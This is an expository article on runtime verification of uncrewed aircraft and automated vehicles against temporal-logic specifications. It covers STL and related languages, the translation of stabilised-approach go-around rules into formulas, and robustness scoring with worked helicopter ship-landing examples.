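# Runtime monitoring of autonomous aircraft and road vehicles against temporal-logic specifications

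## What a monitor is and what it reads

Runtime monitoring checks the behaviour of a computer-controlled system against a precise written requirement. A program or circuit called the monitor reads a record or live stream of the system's behaviour and reports whether that behaviour meets the requirement. Computer scientists, who developed the method for software, usually call it runtime verification. Engineers now also apply it to uncrewed aircraft and automated cars.

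*Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the landing of an uncrewed helicopter on the deck of a moving ship into four steps. The helicopter flies to a point diagonally behind the ship, holds there for a set time, moves above the touchdown point with its heading aligned to the ship's, and descends. The paper uses eight simulated landings, some with wind from the front and others with wind from the side. Each landing lasted about two minutes and produced a log of 22,046 to 25,313 entries, roughly 200 a second.

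Looking at a plot of the flight path from such a log is not enough to tell whether the helicopter flew the manoeuvre as required. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) shows a landing that fails its requirement because the helicopter is slightly off the correct diagonal position, although the plotted path seems to reach the line that marks it.

An engineer could instead write a checking program by hand. Schirmer's doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), gives an example for a much simpler requirement: after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive altimeter readings within one second. The program is about forty lines long, needs a separate timer, and contains a bug. When the second ends, the timer checks only the most recent readings, so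 the program falsely reports a violation if the aircraft climbed promptly and then levelled off.

In runtime verification, the engineer writes only the requirement, in a language with an exact meaning, and a tool builds the checking program. This written requirement is the *specification*. The log becomes a *trace*, a finite sequence of states at regular time steps. In the simplest version of the landing example, each state has seven numbers: three coordinates for the helicopter, three for the ship, and the ship's heading. The monitor reports a *verdict*, which may be true, false or undecided, or may be a number called the robustness. The sign of the robustness separates success from failure, and its size gives the margin.

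According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, some researchers use the term "monitoring" only when the monitor also interacts with the system. Schirmer, however, treats runtime monitoring and runtime verification as synonyms.

### Between testing and proof

Testers choose scenarios, run the system through them and inspect the results. This takes little effort and exercises the real system, but it covers only the scenarios they thought to choose. For a ship landing, nobody can run every combination of wind, waves, ship speed and sensor error.

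In formal verification, engineers build a mathematical model *M* of the system and prove that every possible run of the model satisfies the specification φ. In symbols, for all σ in runs(*M*), σ ⊨ φ, where σ is a trace and ⊨ means "satisfies". In model checking, a computer does this exhaustively and, if the property fails, returns a counterexample, which *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) describes as a behaviour the model allows and the property forbids. No amount of testing gives a guarantee this strong, but formal verification scales badly once the model has to include continuous physical motion, as any useful model of a helicopter in gusty air must.

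The proof also applies to a model of the vehicle, and the vehicle may differ from that model. In an article for *ERCIM News*, the computer scientist Martin Leucker points out that a verified program can still misbehave because of a compiler bug or because its environment differs from the one assumed in the proof. Some proofs depend on assumptions about the environment, and in *Teaching Runtime Verification* Leucker recommends checking those assumptions during operation. In safety-critical systems, he would monitor even properties that have already been proved.

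Runtime verification checks one actual run of a system instead of all possible runs. The monitor receives the run's trace σ and determines whether it satisfies the specification φ, written σ ⊨ φ. It needs no model of the system's internals, so it also works on black boxes, such as a machine-learned component about which little can be proved. However, a correct verdict applies only to the monitored run, so verifying one landing doesn't show that the next will satisfy φ. *Runtime Monitoring*, from the Austrian Institute of Technology's (AIT) catalogue of verification techniques, notes that analysing individual traces cannot by itself establish confidence that a system is correct.

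In practice, testing and monitoring overlap. Choosing the wind conditions for the eight simulated landings was part of testing, and a monitor then evaluated the logs. But monitoring can also continue after the tests are over, on every flight the aircraft makes.

Schirmer adds that a generated monitor is correct by construction, given a formal proof of the translation from specification to code. This is an advantage over the forty handwritten lines, but the proof covers only the translation, so a monitor that correctly implements a wrong requirement still gives wrong verdicts. The same thesis reports critical and previously unknown errors in existing avionics specifications.

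### Finished recordings and live ones

An offline monitor works on a recording after the run has ended. The whole trace is available, so the algorithm can pass over it several times, read it backwards or jump to any position. Time and memory seldom limit the analysis, because no pending decision depends on the result and the computation need not happen on board. The landing log does not mark when the approach ended and the hold began, but an offline algorithm can try every candidate moment and keep the one that fits the specification best.

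An online monitor runs while the vehicle is moving. It must process states one at a time, in the order they arrive, often on a small on-board computer, and fast enough for the verdict to be useful. Ideally, its designers can guarantee an upper limit on its time and memory use before take-off. The monitor has no access to future states, so it may have to delay a verdict. If a condition must hold for five seconds, for example, the monitor cannot report success after three.

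Some requirements can keep a monitor waiting indefinitely. A flight still in progress cannot violate "the helicopter eventually lands" if there is no deadline, because the helicopter might still land later. This is one reason why *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* describes the properties that can be verified at runtime as a strict subset of those that can be model checked. A ten-minute deadline would make the landing requirement easy to monitor.

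The two modes serve different stages of a vehicle's life. During development, engineers find faults and collect evidence for certification by running monitors on simulations, tests with the real flight hardware in a simulated world, and flight logs. In operation, an online monitor serves as a safety net. In run-time assurance, for example, it switches control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function when the vehicle risks violating a safety limit. Schirmer opens the offline part of his thesis with a claim he labels a "hot take" from 2025, that offline monitoring currently has more impact on autonomous systems than online monitoring. He presents this as an opinion and doesn't support it with a count of deployments.

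### From the sensors to the monitor and back

A monitor can check only the signals it receives. AIT therefore requires the observable interface to include every signal used in the formal requirements. In its example of an automated valet-parking system, one trace holds the positions, speeds and directions of the other moving objects in the parking zone, and a second holds the car's own position, speed and turning angle. Without the first trace, a monitor could not check a requirement about keeping clear of pedestrians.

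The landing has the same structure, since every condition in it relates the helicopter to the ship. *Demo Abstract* (Schirmer, Dauer and colleagues, 2024) presents a segmentation tool that takes the position and heading of both the helicopter and the ship from the system. The tool computes the touchdown point from the ship's position.

Instrumentation is the wiring or code that brings these signals out of the vehicle. Hardware instrumentation adds physical lines that mirror a signal to the monitor. Software instrumentation adds code to firmware, drivers or middleware to publish events over existing links, such as the CAN bus that connects a car's control units. In the most convenient case, the signals already travel over a shared bus and the monitor only has to read them. Schirmer advises extracting only the signals that the specification needs, because instrumentation adds overhead and changes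 the system under observation.

Designers must also choose where the monitor runs. On the vehicle's own computer, it can read internal data such as processor load, delays are short, and the monitor and system share a clock. On a separate computer, either can keep running if the other crashes, but the monitor can read fewer signals and the clocks must be synchronised. Another choice is whether the system waits for the monitor. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges existing methods along a spectrum. At the synchronous end, the system pauses at each event until the monitor has processed it. At the asynchronous end, the system continues while the monitor catches up, which disturbs the system less but may delay the verdict.

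The point in the data path where the monitor reads its signals also matters. Raw sensor readings are noisy, so a monitor often reads the output of the computer that processes them, and its verdict is then based on estimates. Satellite positioning sometimes produces sudden jumps, and a jump of several metres during the hold looks in the trace exactly like a helicopter that has left its position.

An online monitor sends its verdict back to the vehicle, where it may command an actuator directly or go to a computer that selects the response. For example, a monitor that detects that an aircraft has left its authorised flight area might release a parachute. With an offline monitor, engineers read the report and change the controller.

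### A language for conditions over time

The requirement "hold behind the ship for five seconds" combines a condition on a single instant, being behind the ship, with a condition on a sequence of instants, staying there for five seconds. Temporal logic expresses these two kinds of condition separately. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Linear temporal logic, which came out of his work, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". It can specify the order of events but not the time between them in seconds. For example, if *atA* and *atB* mean that an aircraft is at waypoints A and B, the formula (not *atB*) until *atA* requires the aircraft to reach A before B, however long that takes.

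Lecture slides titled *Signal Temporal Logic* credit Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger with adding time intervals to the operators of temporal logic in 1991. Maler and Ničković then adapted the logic to continuously varying quantities in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), creating signal temporal logic (STL). They worked on electronic circuits, and Ničković explains in his doctoral thesis that he turned to monitoring as a lighter technique because formal verification of non-trivial continuous systems remained very difficult. Flight presents the same difficulty, and STL was easy to apply there.

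The smallest unit of an STL formula is the atomic proposition, a basic condition on one state. Each atomic proposition *p* has a function *f* that turns a state into a real number, and *p* is true when *f* ≥ 0. For "behind the ship", Schirmer uses *f* = 2 − *d*, where *d* is the helicopter's distance in metres from a point 20 metres behind the ship and 20 metres up. The proposition is true at a distance of 1.5 metres, where *f* = 0.5, and false at 2.3 metres, where *f* = −0.3.

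Formulas combine such propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with three operators that look ahead in the trace:

| Operator | Meaning at a given moment | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| always, □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from a to b from now | □[0,5 s] *diagonalBehind*: the helicopter stays at the hold point for the next five seconds |
| eventually, ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from a to b from now | ◇[0,30 s] *landed*: the aircraft is on the ground within 30 seconds |
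| until, φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment from a to b from now, and φ holds at every moment before that | *alignedHeading* U *aboveTouchdown*: the heading stays aligned until the helicopter is above the deck |

An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace. Operators can also be nested, and their order matters. The formula ◇□[0,5 s] *diagonalBehind* requires the helicopter to stay in position continuously for five seconds at some point in the trace. At 200 states a second, that is 1,000 time steps, the bound in the specification for the simulated landings. Reversing the operators gives □◇[0,5 s] *diagonalBehind*, which a helicopter could satisfy even if it repeatedly drifted away, provided it always returned within five seconds.

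Maler and Ničković give an example of a circuit requirement with the same nesting. After a trigger, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The formula for a voltage settling is nearly the same as the one for a helicopter settling.

Authors differ on what a formula should mean at the last state of a recording. Under Schirmer's definition, an atomic proposition is false after the trace ends. So if the log breaks off three seconds into the only hold, the five-second requirement fails, even if the helicopter was in perfect position at the time.

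"Until" is also easy to misread. The formula in the table requires an aligned heading at every state before the helicopter arrives above the deck, but not at the state of arrival. The specification for the eight simulated landings essentially uses ◇(*aboveTouchdown* ∧ *alignedHeading*), which requires alignment on arrival and permits any heading on the way. The English phrase "moves above the touchdown point with its heading aligned" fits both formulas, so whoever writes the specification has to find out which one the pilots want.

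## Turning flight requirements into formulas

Most flight requirements begin as prose for pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2009 briefing note *Stabilized Approach* lists nine criteria an airliner should meet in the last part of its descent to the runway. If the aircraft doesn't meet them, the crew should break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). The Foundation's task force had studied 76 landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that unstabilised approaches, either low and slow or high and fast, were a causal factor in 66 percent of them.

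Pilots can apply such a note with judgement, but a monitor needs a number or a signal for every phrase, so the engineer who writes the formula has to supply whatever the note leaves out.

### From criteria to atomic propositions

Four of the criteria concern quantities that aircraft already measure. Each becomes an atomic proposition that is true when its functions are zero or positive:

- *speedOK*: *v* − VREF ≥ 0 and VREF + 20 − *v* ≥ 0, where *v* is the indicated airspeed in knots and VREF is the reference landing speed.
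- *sinkOK*: 1,000 − *s* ≥ 0, where *s* is the rate of descent in feet per minute.
- *onPath*: 1 − |*g*| ≥ 0 and 1 − |*l*| ≥ 0, where *g* and *l* are the vertical and sideways deviations from the radio beams that lead to the runway. The unit is the dot, a mark on the cockpit display.
- *configured*: the landing gear is down and the flaps are in the landing position. These are switch positions with no natural margin, so the function can simply be 1 when both are right and −1 otherwise.

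The approach is *stable* when all four hold:

*stable* = *speedOK* ∧ *sinkOK* ∧ *onPath* ∧ *configured*

The sink rate and its limit need to be in the same unit. If the sink rate arrives in feet per second and the engineer leaves the limit at 1,000, which is in feet per minute, the monitor will never report a violation, because the equivalent limit is about 17 feet per second.

Other criteria are harder to translate. The aircraft should need only small changes in heading and pitch, but the note doesn't define "small". The crew should also have finished its briefings and checklists, which no flight sensor measures. An engineer can leave such criteria out, but a verdict of "true" then means only that the flight met the remaining criteria in the pilots' rule.

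The thresholds are a matter of policy. In its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), the Foundation proposed new values for the industry to validate. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, lists values typical of airline procedures.

| | Briefing note, 2009 | Proposal, 2017 | Typical airline rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | VREF to VREF + 20 knots | VREF to VREF + 10 knots | VREF − 5 to VREF + 10 or + 20 knots |
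| Sink rate | at most 1,000 ft/min | at most 1,000 ft/min | 1,000 ft/min |
| Sideways deviation | 1 dot | 1 dot | ½ to 1 dot |
| Height by which the approach must be stable | 1,000 ft on instruments, 500 ft in visual conditions | 500 ft | 1,000 ft on instruments, 500 ft in visual conditions |
| Height from which a go-around is compulsory | the same heights | 300 ft | usually the same heights |

These differences can reverse a verdict. Suppose VREF is 140 knots and the weather is clear. An aircraft that crosses 500 feet at 162 knots and slows to 150 knots by 300 feet breaks the 2009 rule but satisfies the 2017 one. An aircraft that holds 155 knots down to the runway satisfies the 2009 rule but breaks the 2017 one.

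### When the rule applies

A first attempt at the formula might be

□(*h* ≤ 500 → *stable*)

where *h* is the height in feet and the arrow means "implies": whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. Every normal landing violates this formula. After touchdown the height is still below 500 feet, and braking soon takes the speed below VREF. The formula therefore needs another proposition, *approach*, which limits it to the right part of the flight. One sensible definition makes *approach* true from the start of the final descent until the crew either begins a go-around or deploys the thrust reversers on the runway.

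The height also needs a definition. The 2009 note measures it from the airport's elevation, the 2017 proposal from the ground, and Campbell and colleagues from the runway threshold. A radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground below, so if the approach crosses a valley, a monitor that uses one starts applying the rule later than a monitor that uses height above the airport. The 2009 note also sets different heights for instrument and visual conditions, so the monitor needs a signal for the weather, or someone has to set the height before the flight.

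Campbell and colleagues, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, provide some evidence for the 300-foot limit. In the first of three simulator experiments, 18 airline crews had to land from prescribed unstable positions at 500, 300 or 100 feet, even when they would normally have gone around. The researchers measured where and how hard the aircraft touched down. Across the study, lowering the decision height from 500 to 300 feet had little effect on the landings, but lowering it to 100 feet had a significant effect. However, the crews flew by hand and without passengers or a schedule, and the researchers advise interpreting the results conservatively.

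### The duty to go around

The next step is to require a response when the approach is unstable:

□((*approach* ∧ *h* ≤ 500 ∧ ¬*stable*) → ◇[0,*T*] *goAround*)

The 2009 note calls for an "immediate" go-around but doesn't give *T* a value in seconds. A reasonable value depends on what *goAround* means. Jet engines take time to build up thrust, and the Flight Safety Foundation cites a US certification rule that bases climb performance on the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moves the levers from idle. An aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet per minute loses 200 feet in that time. A crew that reacted at once could miss a five-second limit if *goAround* means that the aircraft is climbing, but five seconds is generous if it means that the pilot has pressed the go-around switch. The rest of this example uses the switch definition and sets *T* to five seconds.

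The formula still demands a go-around after a single gust. The 2009 note exempts deviations that are only transient, and the 2017 proposal accepts "momentary overshoots" but not frequent or sustained ones. Neither gives a duration. If the engineer settles on two seconds, the formula becomes

□((*approach* ∧ *h* ≤ 500 ∧ □[0,2 s] ¬*stable*) → ◇[0,7 s] *goAround*)

Both intervals start when the deviation begins. The limit is seven seconds because the crew gets two seconds in which the deviation may still prove momentary and five more to act. Writing ◇[2 s,7 s] instead would be a mistake, because a crew that pressed the switch after one second would then violate the rule.

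The tolerance also reaches further than the note intends. The 2009 text allows transient deviations only below the minimum height, and an aircraft that arrives at that height unstable has to go around immediately. This takes a second formula:

□((*approach* ∧ *atGate* ∧ ¬*stable*) → ◇[0,5 s] *goAround*)

Here *atGate* is true in the first state at or below 500 feet. The monitor has to compare two successive readings to find that state, because a sampled trace may jump from 503 feet to 498.

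The condition □[0,2 s] ¬*stable* is true if the aircraft is too fast for one second and then sinks too quickly for the next, even though neither deviation lasted two seconds. An engineer who wants to time each parameter separately has to write a formula for each. To rule out "frequent" overshoots, the monitor must count them, but STL has no operator for counting.

A monitor with this rule would find many violations in airline data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, about 96 percent of approaches are stable, and only about 3 percent of the others end in a go-around. Crews therefore continue an unstable approach in about 39 of every 1,000 approaches. Crews told the Foundation's researchers that the existing criteria were unrealistic for most real approaches, so pilots would consider many of these violations harmless even if the formula expressed the rule correctly.

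### Rules for traffic patterns, and rules learned from data

Some researchers have written formulas for a whole landing pattern. Pilots at airports without a control tower normally fly a rectangular circuit. They fly parallel to the runway in the direction opposite to landing (the downwind leg), turn across its end (the base leg), and turn again to descend towards it (final). Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, express this in STL as

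◇(*downwind* ∧ ◇(*base* ∧ ◇□ *final*))

where each proposition means that the aircraft is in the corresponding region. The nested operators put the three regions in order, and the last part requires the aircraft to remain on final until the end of the trace. The formula is loose, however. An aircraft could fly across the final approach path first, or wander off between two legs, and still satisfy it.

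The researchers used the formula to guide a planner. They used 111 days of transponder data from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport to train a program to imitate pilots. A search algorithm then chose among 30 possible manoeuvres, favouring those that better satisfied the formula. They tested the planner on 100 random pairs of start and goal in a simulator without wind. For the better of two imitation methods, adding the formulas for landing and take-off raised the share of flights that reached their goal from 0.1 to 0.7, and the average score for satisfying the formulas from 0.4 to 0.8. Landings were harder than take-offs, and the success rate for landings from the east was only 0.3. The experiment shows that a short handwritten formula can add information missing from noisy recordings, but the researchers do not guarantee that the planner will satisfy the formula.

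A formula can also be learned from data. In *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) start with trajectories that experts have labelled regular or anomalous. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the structure of an STL formula that separates the two groups, and a second step adjusts its numerical parameters. One of their two test cases was detecting anomalous trajectories in naval surveillance.

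This method needs the labels because crews nearly always continue an unstable approach, and an algorithm that treated ordinary airline practice as correct would learn that this is allowed.

### Five levels of requirement

The stabilised-approach rule concerns the aircraft as a whole. Other requirements concern a single sensor, or the permission to fly at all. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, sort them into five levels:

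| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a single component | The laser scanner produces a value every second. |
| System | a group of related components | The acceleration readings over one second add up to the change in velocity. |
| Aircraft | the outputs of several systems | After a climb command, the altimeter shows a climb within one second. |
| Mission | whether the flight can achieve its purpose | The aircraft flies to waypoint G by way of A and then B. |
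| Operation | the limits within which any mission must stay | When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft begins a safe landing within 30 seconds. |

The lower three levels come from existing standards for developing civil aircraft, which require engineers to trace every requirement down to the components and back up. Schirmer and colleagues added the upper two for autonomous aircraft. Their example is a camera drone that fails and falls to the ground once in a thousand hours. The drone isn't safe by the usual standards for aircraft, but the operation may be if the drone flies only over unpopulated areas, which a monitor at the operation level can check.

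### One climb command in four languages

The level of a requirement does not determine the language. That depends on whether the requirement involves time, calculation or space. Besides STL, Schirmer and colleagues' work covers three languages with different strengths:

| Language | Main strength | A requirement that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| STL | thresholds on measured signals, with a margin | Stay within two metres of the hold point for five seconds. |
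| Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) | deadlines in whole time steps, on small flight hardware | After a take-off command, reach 600 feet within 40 seconds. |
| RTLola | calculations on streams of data | The average altitude over one second changes by at most five metres from one second to the next. |
| Spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL) | distances and connections between places | An emergency landing site is always within one kilometre. |

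The climb rule makes a good comparison, in the precise form that requires three rising readings within the second. In MLTL, Schirmer writes it as

□(*alt_cmd* > 0 → ◇[0,1] *alt_increased_more_than_3*)

Every proposition in MLTL is either true or false. *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system* (Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues, 2021) describes small checking programs that first turn a reading into an answer to a question such as "is the altitude above 1,000 feet?". The climb rule needs a checker that compares three altimeter readings, so much of the requirement is in the checker rather than the formula. MLTL's intervals must also be finite, so the outer "always" strictly needs an upper limit, such as the length of the mission.

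STL can work with the measured values. If *w* is the vertical speed in feet per second, a natural formula is □(*climbCommand* → ◇[0,1 s] *w* ≥ 1). A climb at 1.5 feet per second passes with a margin of 0.5. But each atomic proposition in STL depends on only one state, so it can't compare the present altitude with an earlier one. The engineer has to use vertical speed, as here, or store earlier readings in the state.

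RTLola, which treats each signal as a stream of values and can refer back to earlier ones, expresses the whole rule in three lines. The first declares the command and the altitude as inputs. The second defines a stream that is true when each of the last two altitude readings is higher than the one before it. The third starts a watch at each climb command and reports a violation after one second unless that stream becomes true first. Even this version involves a choice that the English sentence leaves open, because it counts readings taken before the command. An aircraft that was already climbing can therefore pass at the first reading after the command.

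The same features would let RTLola count "frequent" overshoots on an approach. It can also start a separate timer for each new waypoint that arrives during a flight. These features can increase memory use. A monitor can update an average as readings arrive, but for a median it has to keep all the readings in the time window. The number of timers also has no upper limit if new waypoints keep arriving and the aircraft never reaches the old ones. Schirmer therefore advises engineers to restrict what monitors may calculate during flight.

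STREL represents places as points in a network and has operators such as "somewhere within this distance". It adds nothing to the climb rule, which involves no relation between places, but the rule about emergency landing sites becomes □ somewhere[0,1000] (*node* = *emergency_landing_site*), with distances in metres. Schirmer and colleagues' original paper has 200 in this formula, although the English sentence beside it gives the distance as one kilometre. Schirmer's later thesis has 1,000, but a tool would have turned either number into a working monitor.

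### Structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, demonstrate it with a rule for drones: while flying, remain at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruding aircraft. The engineer enters it as a sentence with up to six fields:

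- **Scope** (optional): the mode in which the rule applies, here flight mode.
- **Condition** (optional): an event that brings the rule into force. This example has none.
- **Component**: the part of the system that must comply, here the aircraft.
- **Shall**: the fixed keyword that marks an obligation.
- **Timing** (optional): when the response must hold, here always.
- **Response**: what must be true, here *horizontal_intruder_distance* > 250 or *vertical_intruder_distance* > 50.

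FRET then produces a formula that refers to future states, as in STL, and a past-time formula that a monitor can evaluate at every moment without waiting for later states. The tool also explains the sentence in words and in a diagram, and it can display example traces so the engineer can check the meaning. A second program converts the past-time formula into a monitor for Copilot, NASA's framework for monitors in flight software.

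The go-around requirement fits the same fields. The scope is the approach, the condition is an unstable aircraft below the minimum height, the timing is five seconds and the response is the go-around. In FRET, a condition takes effect when it becomes true, so the five seconds start at that moment. If the timing field is empty, the engineer can also see that the time limit is missing.

The form doesn't ensure that the content is right. For example, "at least 250 feet" includes exactly 250, but the response field above excludes it. Dutle and colleagues also describe the drone's corresponding setting as 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically, a much stricter rule than the one with "or". The names in a FRET sentence are also arbitrary, so someone has to connect each one to a real signal on the aircraft. When the paper appeared, the team was systematically testing the translation into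 logic on traces up to a certain length and had begun working towards a full proof.

A language model can also draft a formula from ordinary English. But the 2009 briefing note doesn't define "immediate" in seconds, so any number in the draft would be a guess until an engineer confirmed it.

### Objections from practice

Schirmer and colleagues give several arguments against using these languages. No single language covers every type of requirement, so a project may need several. Most of the tools come from universities and still change as research continues. Engineers don't learn formal languages in their normal training and will want to see a clear benefit before learning one. Many companies already have handwritten monitors in approved software, and replacing them costs money.

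The main argument for using a formula is that it is shorter than the equivalent program and easier to maintain when requirements change. Tools can also analyse it before the flight, for example to calculate how much memory the monitor will need. Writing the formula also exposes gaps in the requirement, such as the approach rule's failure to define "immediate" and "transient".

The last of these points is the most convincing because it holds whichever tool the engineer uses afterwards. The evidence on readability is weaker. It consists mainly of the climb rule, which takes three lines of RTLola and about forty of ordinary code, and several of the researchers develop the languages they recommend. A better test would be a trial in which working engineers wrote and corrected requirements both ways.

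The objection about academic tools is somewhat weaker now. Hammer and colleagues count three tools that meet flight certification requirements: Copilot, the Lola family, which includes RTLola, and R2U2, which runs MLTL monitors. They used R2U2 to check 124 specifications for a drone traffic system on data from real and simulated flights. They still call writing the specifications the biggest bottleneck in using formal methods.

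## Scoring how well a trajectory meets a formula

A monitor that evaluates a formula only to true or false gives the same verdict to a helicopter that held 1.99 metres from the hold point as to one that held ten centimetres from it. It also gives the same "false" to a hold that failed by a hand's width and to a flight that never came near the ship. The robustness score distinguishes these cases. Fainekos and Pappas first proposed the score in 2006 and set out its theory in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). Donzé and Maler restated it for STL and added a second score for timing in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

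### Verdict and score

Schirmer evaluates an atomic proposition on the first state of a trace. Temporal operators reach later states by removing states from the front. If σ[i:] is the trace σ without its first i states, and a and b count time steps, the two meanings of a formula are:

| Formula | σ satisfies it when | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | σ has at least one state, and *f* ≥ 0 in the first | *f* in the first state, or −∞ if σ is empty |
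| ¬φ | σ does not satisfy φ | −ρ(φ, σ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | σ satisfies both | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | σ satisfies at least one | the larger of the two scores |
| □[a,b] φ | σ[i:] satisfies φ for every i from a to b | the minimum of ρ(φ, σ[i:]) over those i |
| ◇[a,b] φ | σ[i:] satisfies φ for some i from a to b | the maximum of ρ(φ, σ[i:]) over those i |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for some i from a to b, σ[i:] satisfies ψ, and σ[j:] satisfies φ for every j < i | the maximum over i of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, σ[i:]) and the lowest ρ(φ, σ[j:]) with j < i |

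The score of an "and" is the minimum of its conditions' scores, because the weakest condition determines whether the whole holds. The score of an "or" is the maximum, because one satisfied condition is enough. "Always" works like an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" works like an "or", so it takes the maximum. Schirmer uses the same rules to build scores for whole manoeuvres.

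### Three samples at the hold point

Suppose the helicopter must eventually stay within two metres of the hold point for three consecutive samples. The formula is ◇□[0,2] *diagonalBehind*, with *f* = 2 − *d*, and the log has six samples:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (m) | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Margin 2 − *d* (m) | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
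| Minimum of this margin and the next two | −3 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | – | – |

"Always" produces the bottom row, and "eventually" takes the largest value in that row. Samples 3 to 5 give a score of 0.2 metres and a verdict of true.

Suppose the position measurement is off by 0.3 metres, and the helicopter was really 2.1 metres away at the fifth sample. The margin there, the third window's minimum and the score all become −0.1, so the helicopter failed the requirement even though its log passes.

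### A score of exactly zero

Schirmer's theorem links the verdict to the score: σ satisfies φ if and only if ρ(φ, σ) ≥ 0. Zero therefore counts as true.

This works for formulas without "not", but it fails for negation when the score is zero. At exactly two metres, *diagonalBehind* is true and scores 0. Its negation is false but also scores 0, so it counts as true under the theorem. The negation step in the thesis's proof derives a score above zero, where the theorem requires zero or above. Donzé and Maler also treat zero as true and have the same problem.

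Fainekos and Pappas avoid it with a weaker result. A positive score means the formula is true, a negative score means it is false, and a score of zero doesn't settle which. This rule is safer because scores of exactly zero can occur. A measured distance is seldom exactly two metres, but a sink rate logged in steps of 100 feet per minute can easily be exactly 1,000. A monitor that needs a verdict in such cases can compute it separately from the score.

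### How much error the verdict can absorb

A position error smaller than 0.2 metres in each sample could not have reversed the verdict in the example, because an error of *e* metres changes the distance by at most *e*, and taking minimums and maximums never enlarges the change.

Fainekos and Pappas generalise this argument. They define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment, and the robustness degree of a signal as its distance from the nearest signals with the opposite verdict. Computing the degree directly is hard, so a monitor uses the minimum and maximum rules. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the size of the resulting score never exceeds the degree, provided each *f* measures a distance, as 2 − *d* does. Every path whose distance from the recorded one is less than the size of the score therefore has the same verdict.

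But the score can understate the degree. In one of their examples, a signal must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. A signal that stays at 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, so it scores 1, but it would have to move by 2 to leave both. The score equals the degree for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always".

In the ship landing, the monitor computes the hold point from the ship's position and heading, so errors in these matter as well as errors in the helicopter's position. The hold point is 20 metres behind the ship, so a heading error of one degree moves it by about 0.35 metres, which is more than the margin in the example.

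Sudden jumps in satellite-derived positions are worse. If the fourth sample read 6 metres instead of 1, the score would fall from 0.2 to −3. Schirmer cites ARP6539, an aviation guidance document under which monitors should tolerate such jumps when they are brief and harmless. A companion monitor can also warn of poor position data. Schirmer's example, written in RTLola, reports when the number of satellites in range, averaged over one second, drops below seven.

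### The end of the recording

The end of the log does not affect the score in the six-sample example. But suppose the log stops after the fourth sample, when the helicopter has been within two metres for only two samples. Schirmer counts a proposition as false after the log ends, so each missing sample gets a margin of −∞ and the score is −1.

Fainekos and Pappas instead cut the window off at the end of the recording. The window that starts at sample 4 then contains only that sample, and the score is 1. Donzé and Maler get the same result by assuming that the last value continues forever. Under both conventions, an unfinished hold can count as a success if the log breaks off early.

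Cutting off a window can leave it empty. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, samples are taken every half second up to 2.0 seconds, and a condition must hold from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds. No sample falls in that window, so the formula is true whatever the vehicle does. Fainekos and Pappas rule out such cases by requiring the recording to last longer than the formula's nested intervals combined.

Schirmer's convention can give different results for formulas that look equivalent. An engineer might define *tooFar* with *f* = *d* − 2 and write ¬*tooFar* in place of *diagonalBehind*. Negation turns the −∞ for a missing sample into +∞, so the four-sample log now passes with a score of 1. His formal definition also lets an unbounded "always" extend past the last state, which would make □*p* false on every finite trace. His explanation shows that he means it to stop at the end of the trace, so a tool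 has to implement it that way.

### Between the samples

If the six samples are one second apart, the helicopter closed in at 2 metres per second between the first two. At that speed, it could drift from 1 metre to 2.4 metres away after the fourth sample and return to 1.8 metres by the fifth, so the log would record a successful hold even though the helicopter had broken it between samples.

Fainekos and Pappas bounded this error. Suppose the vehicle can move at most *E* metres relative to the hold point between samples. If sampling is regular, the formula's time limits fall on sample times, and the recording is long enough, the score of the continuous path differs from the sampled score by at most *E*. In the example, *E* is 2 metres, so a sampled score of 0.2 is too small to guarantee that the continuous path meets the formula. At the same speed, but with the 200 samples a second used in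 the simulated landings, *E* would be 0.01 metres and a score of 0.2 would be enough.

A tool can also assume values between samples. Donzé and Maler join the margins with straight lines. In the example, the margin then rises through zero two-thirds of a second after the second sample and falls through zero a third of a second after the fifth, so the hold lasts 2.67 seconds. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2023) describes a monitoring library whose continuous-time mode keeps each value until the next sample arrives. The hold then lasts three seconds. A requirement to hold for 2.8 seconds would fail with the first method and pass with the second.

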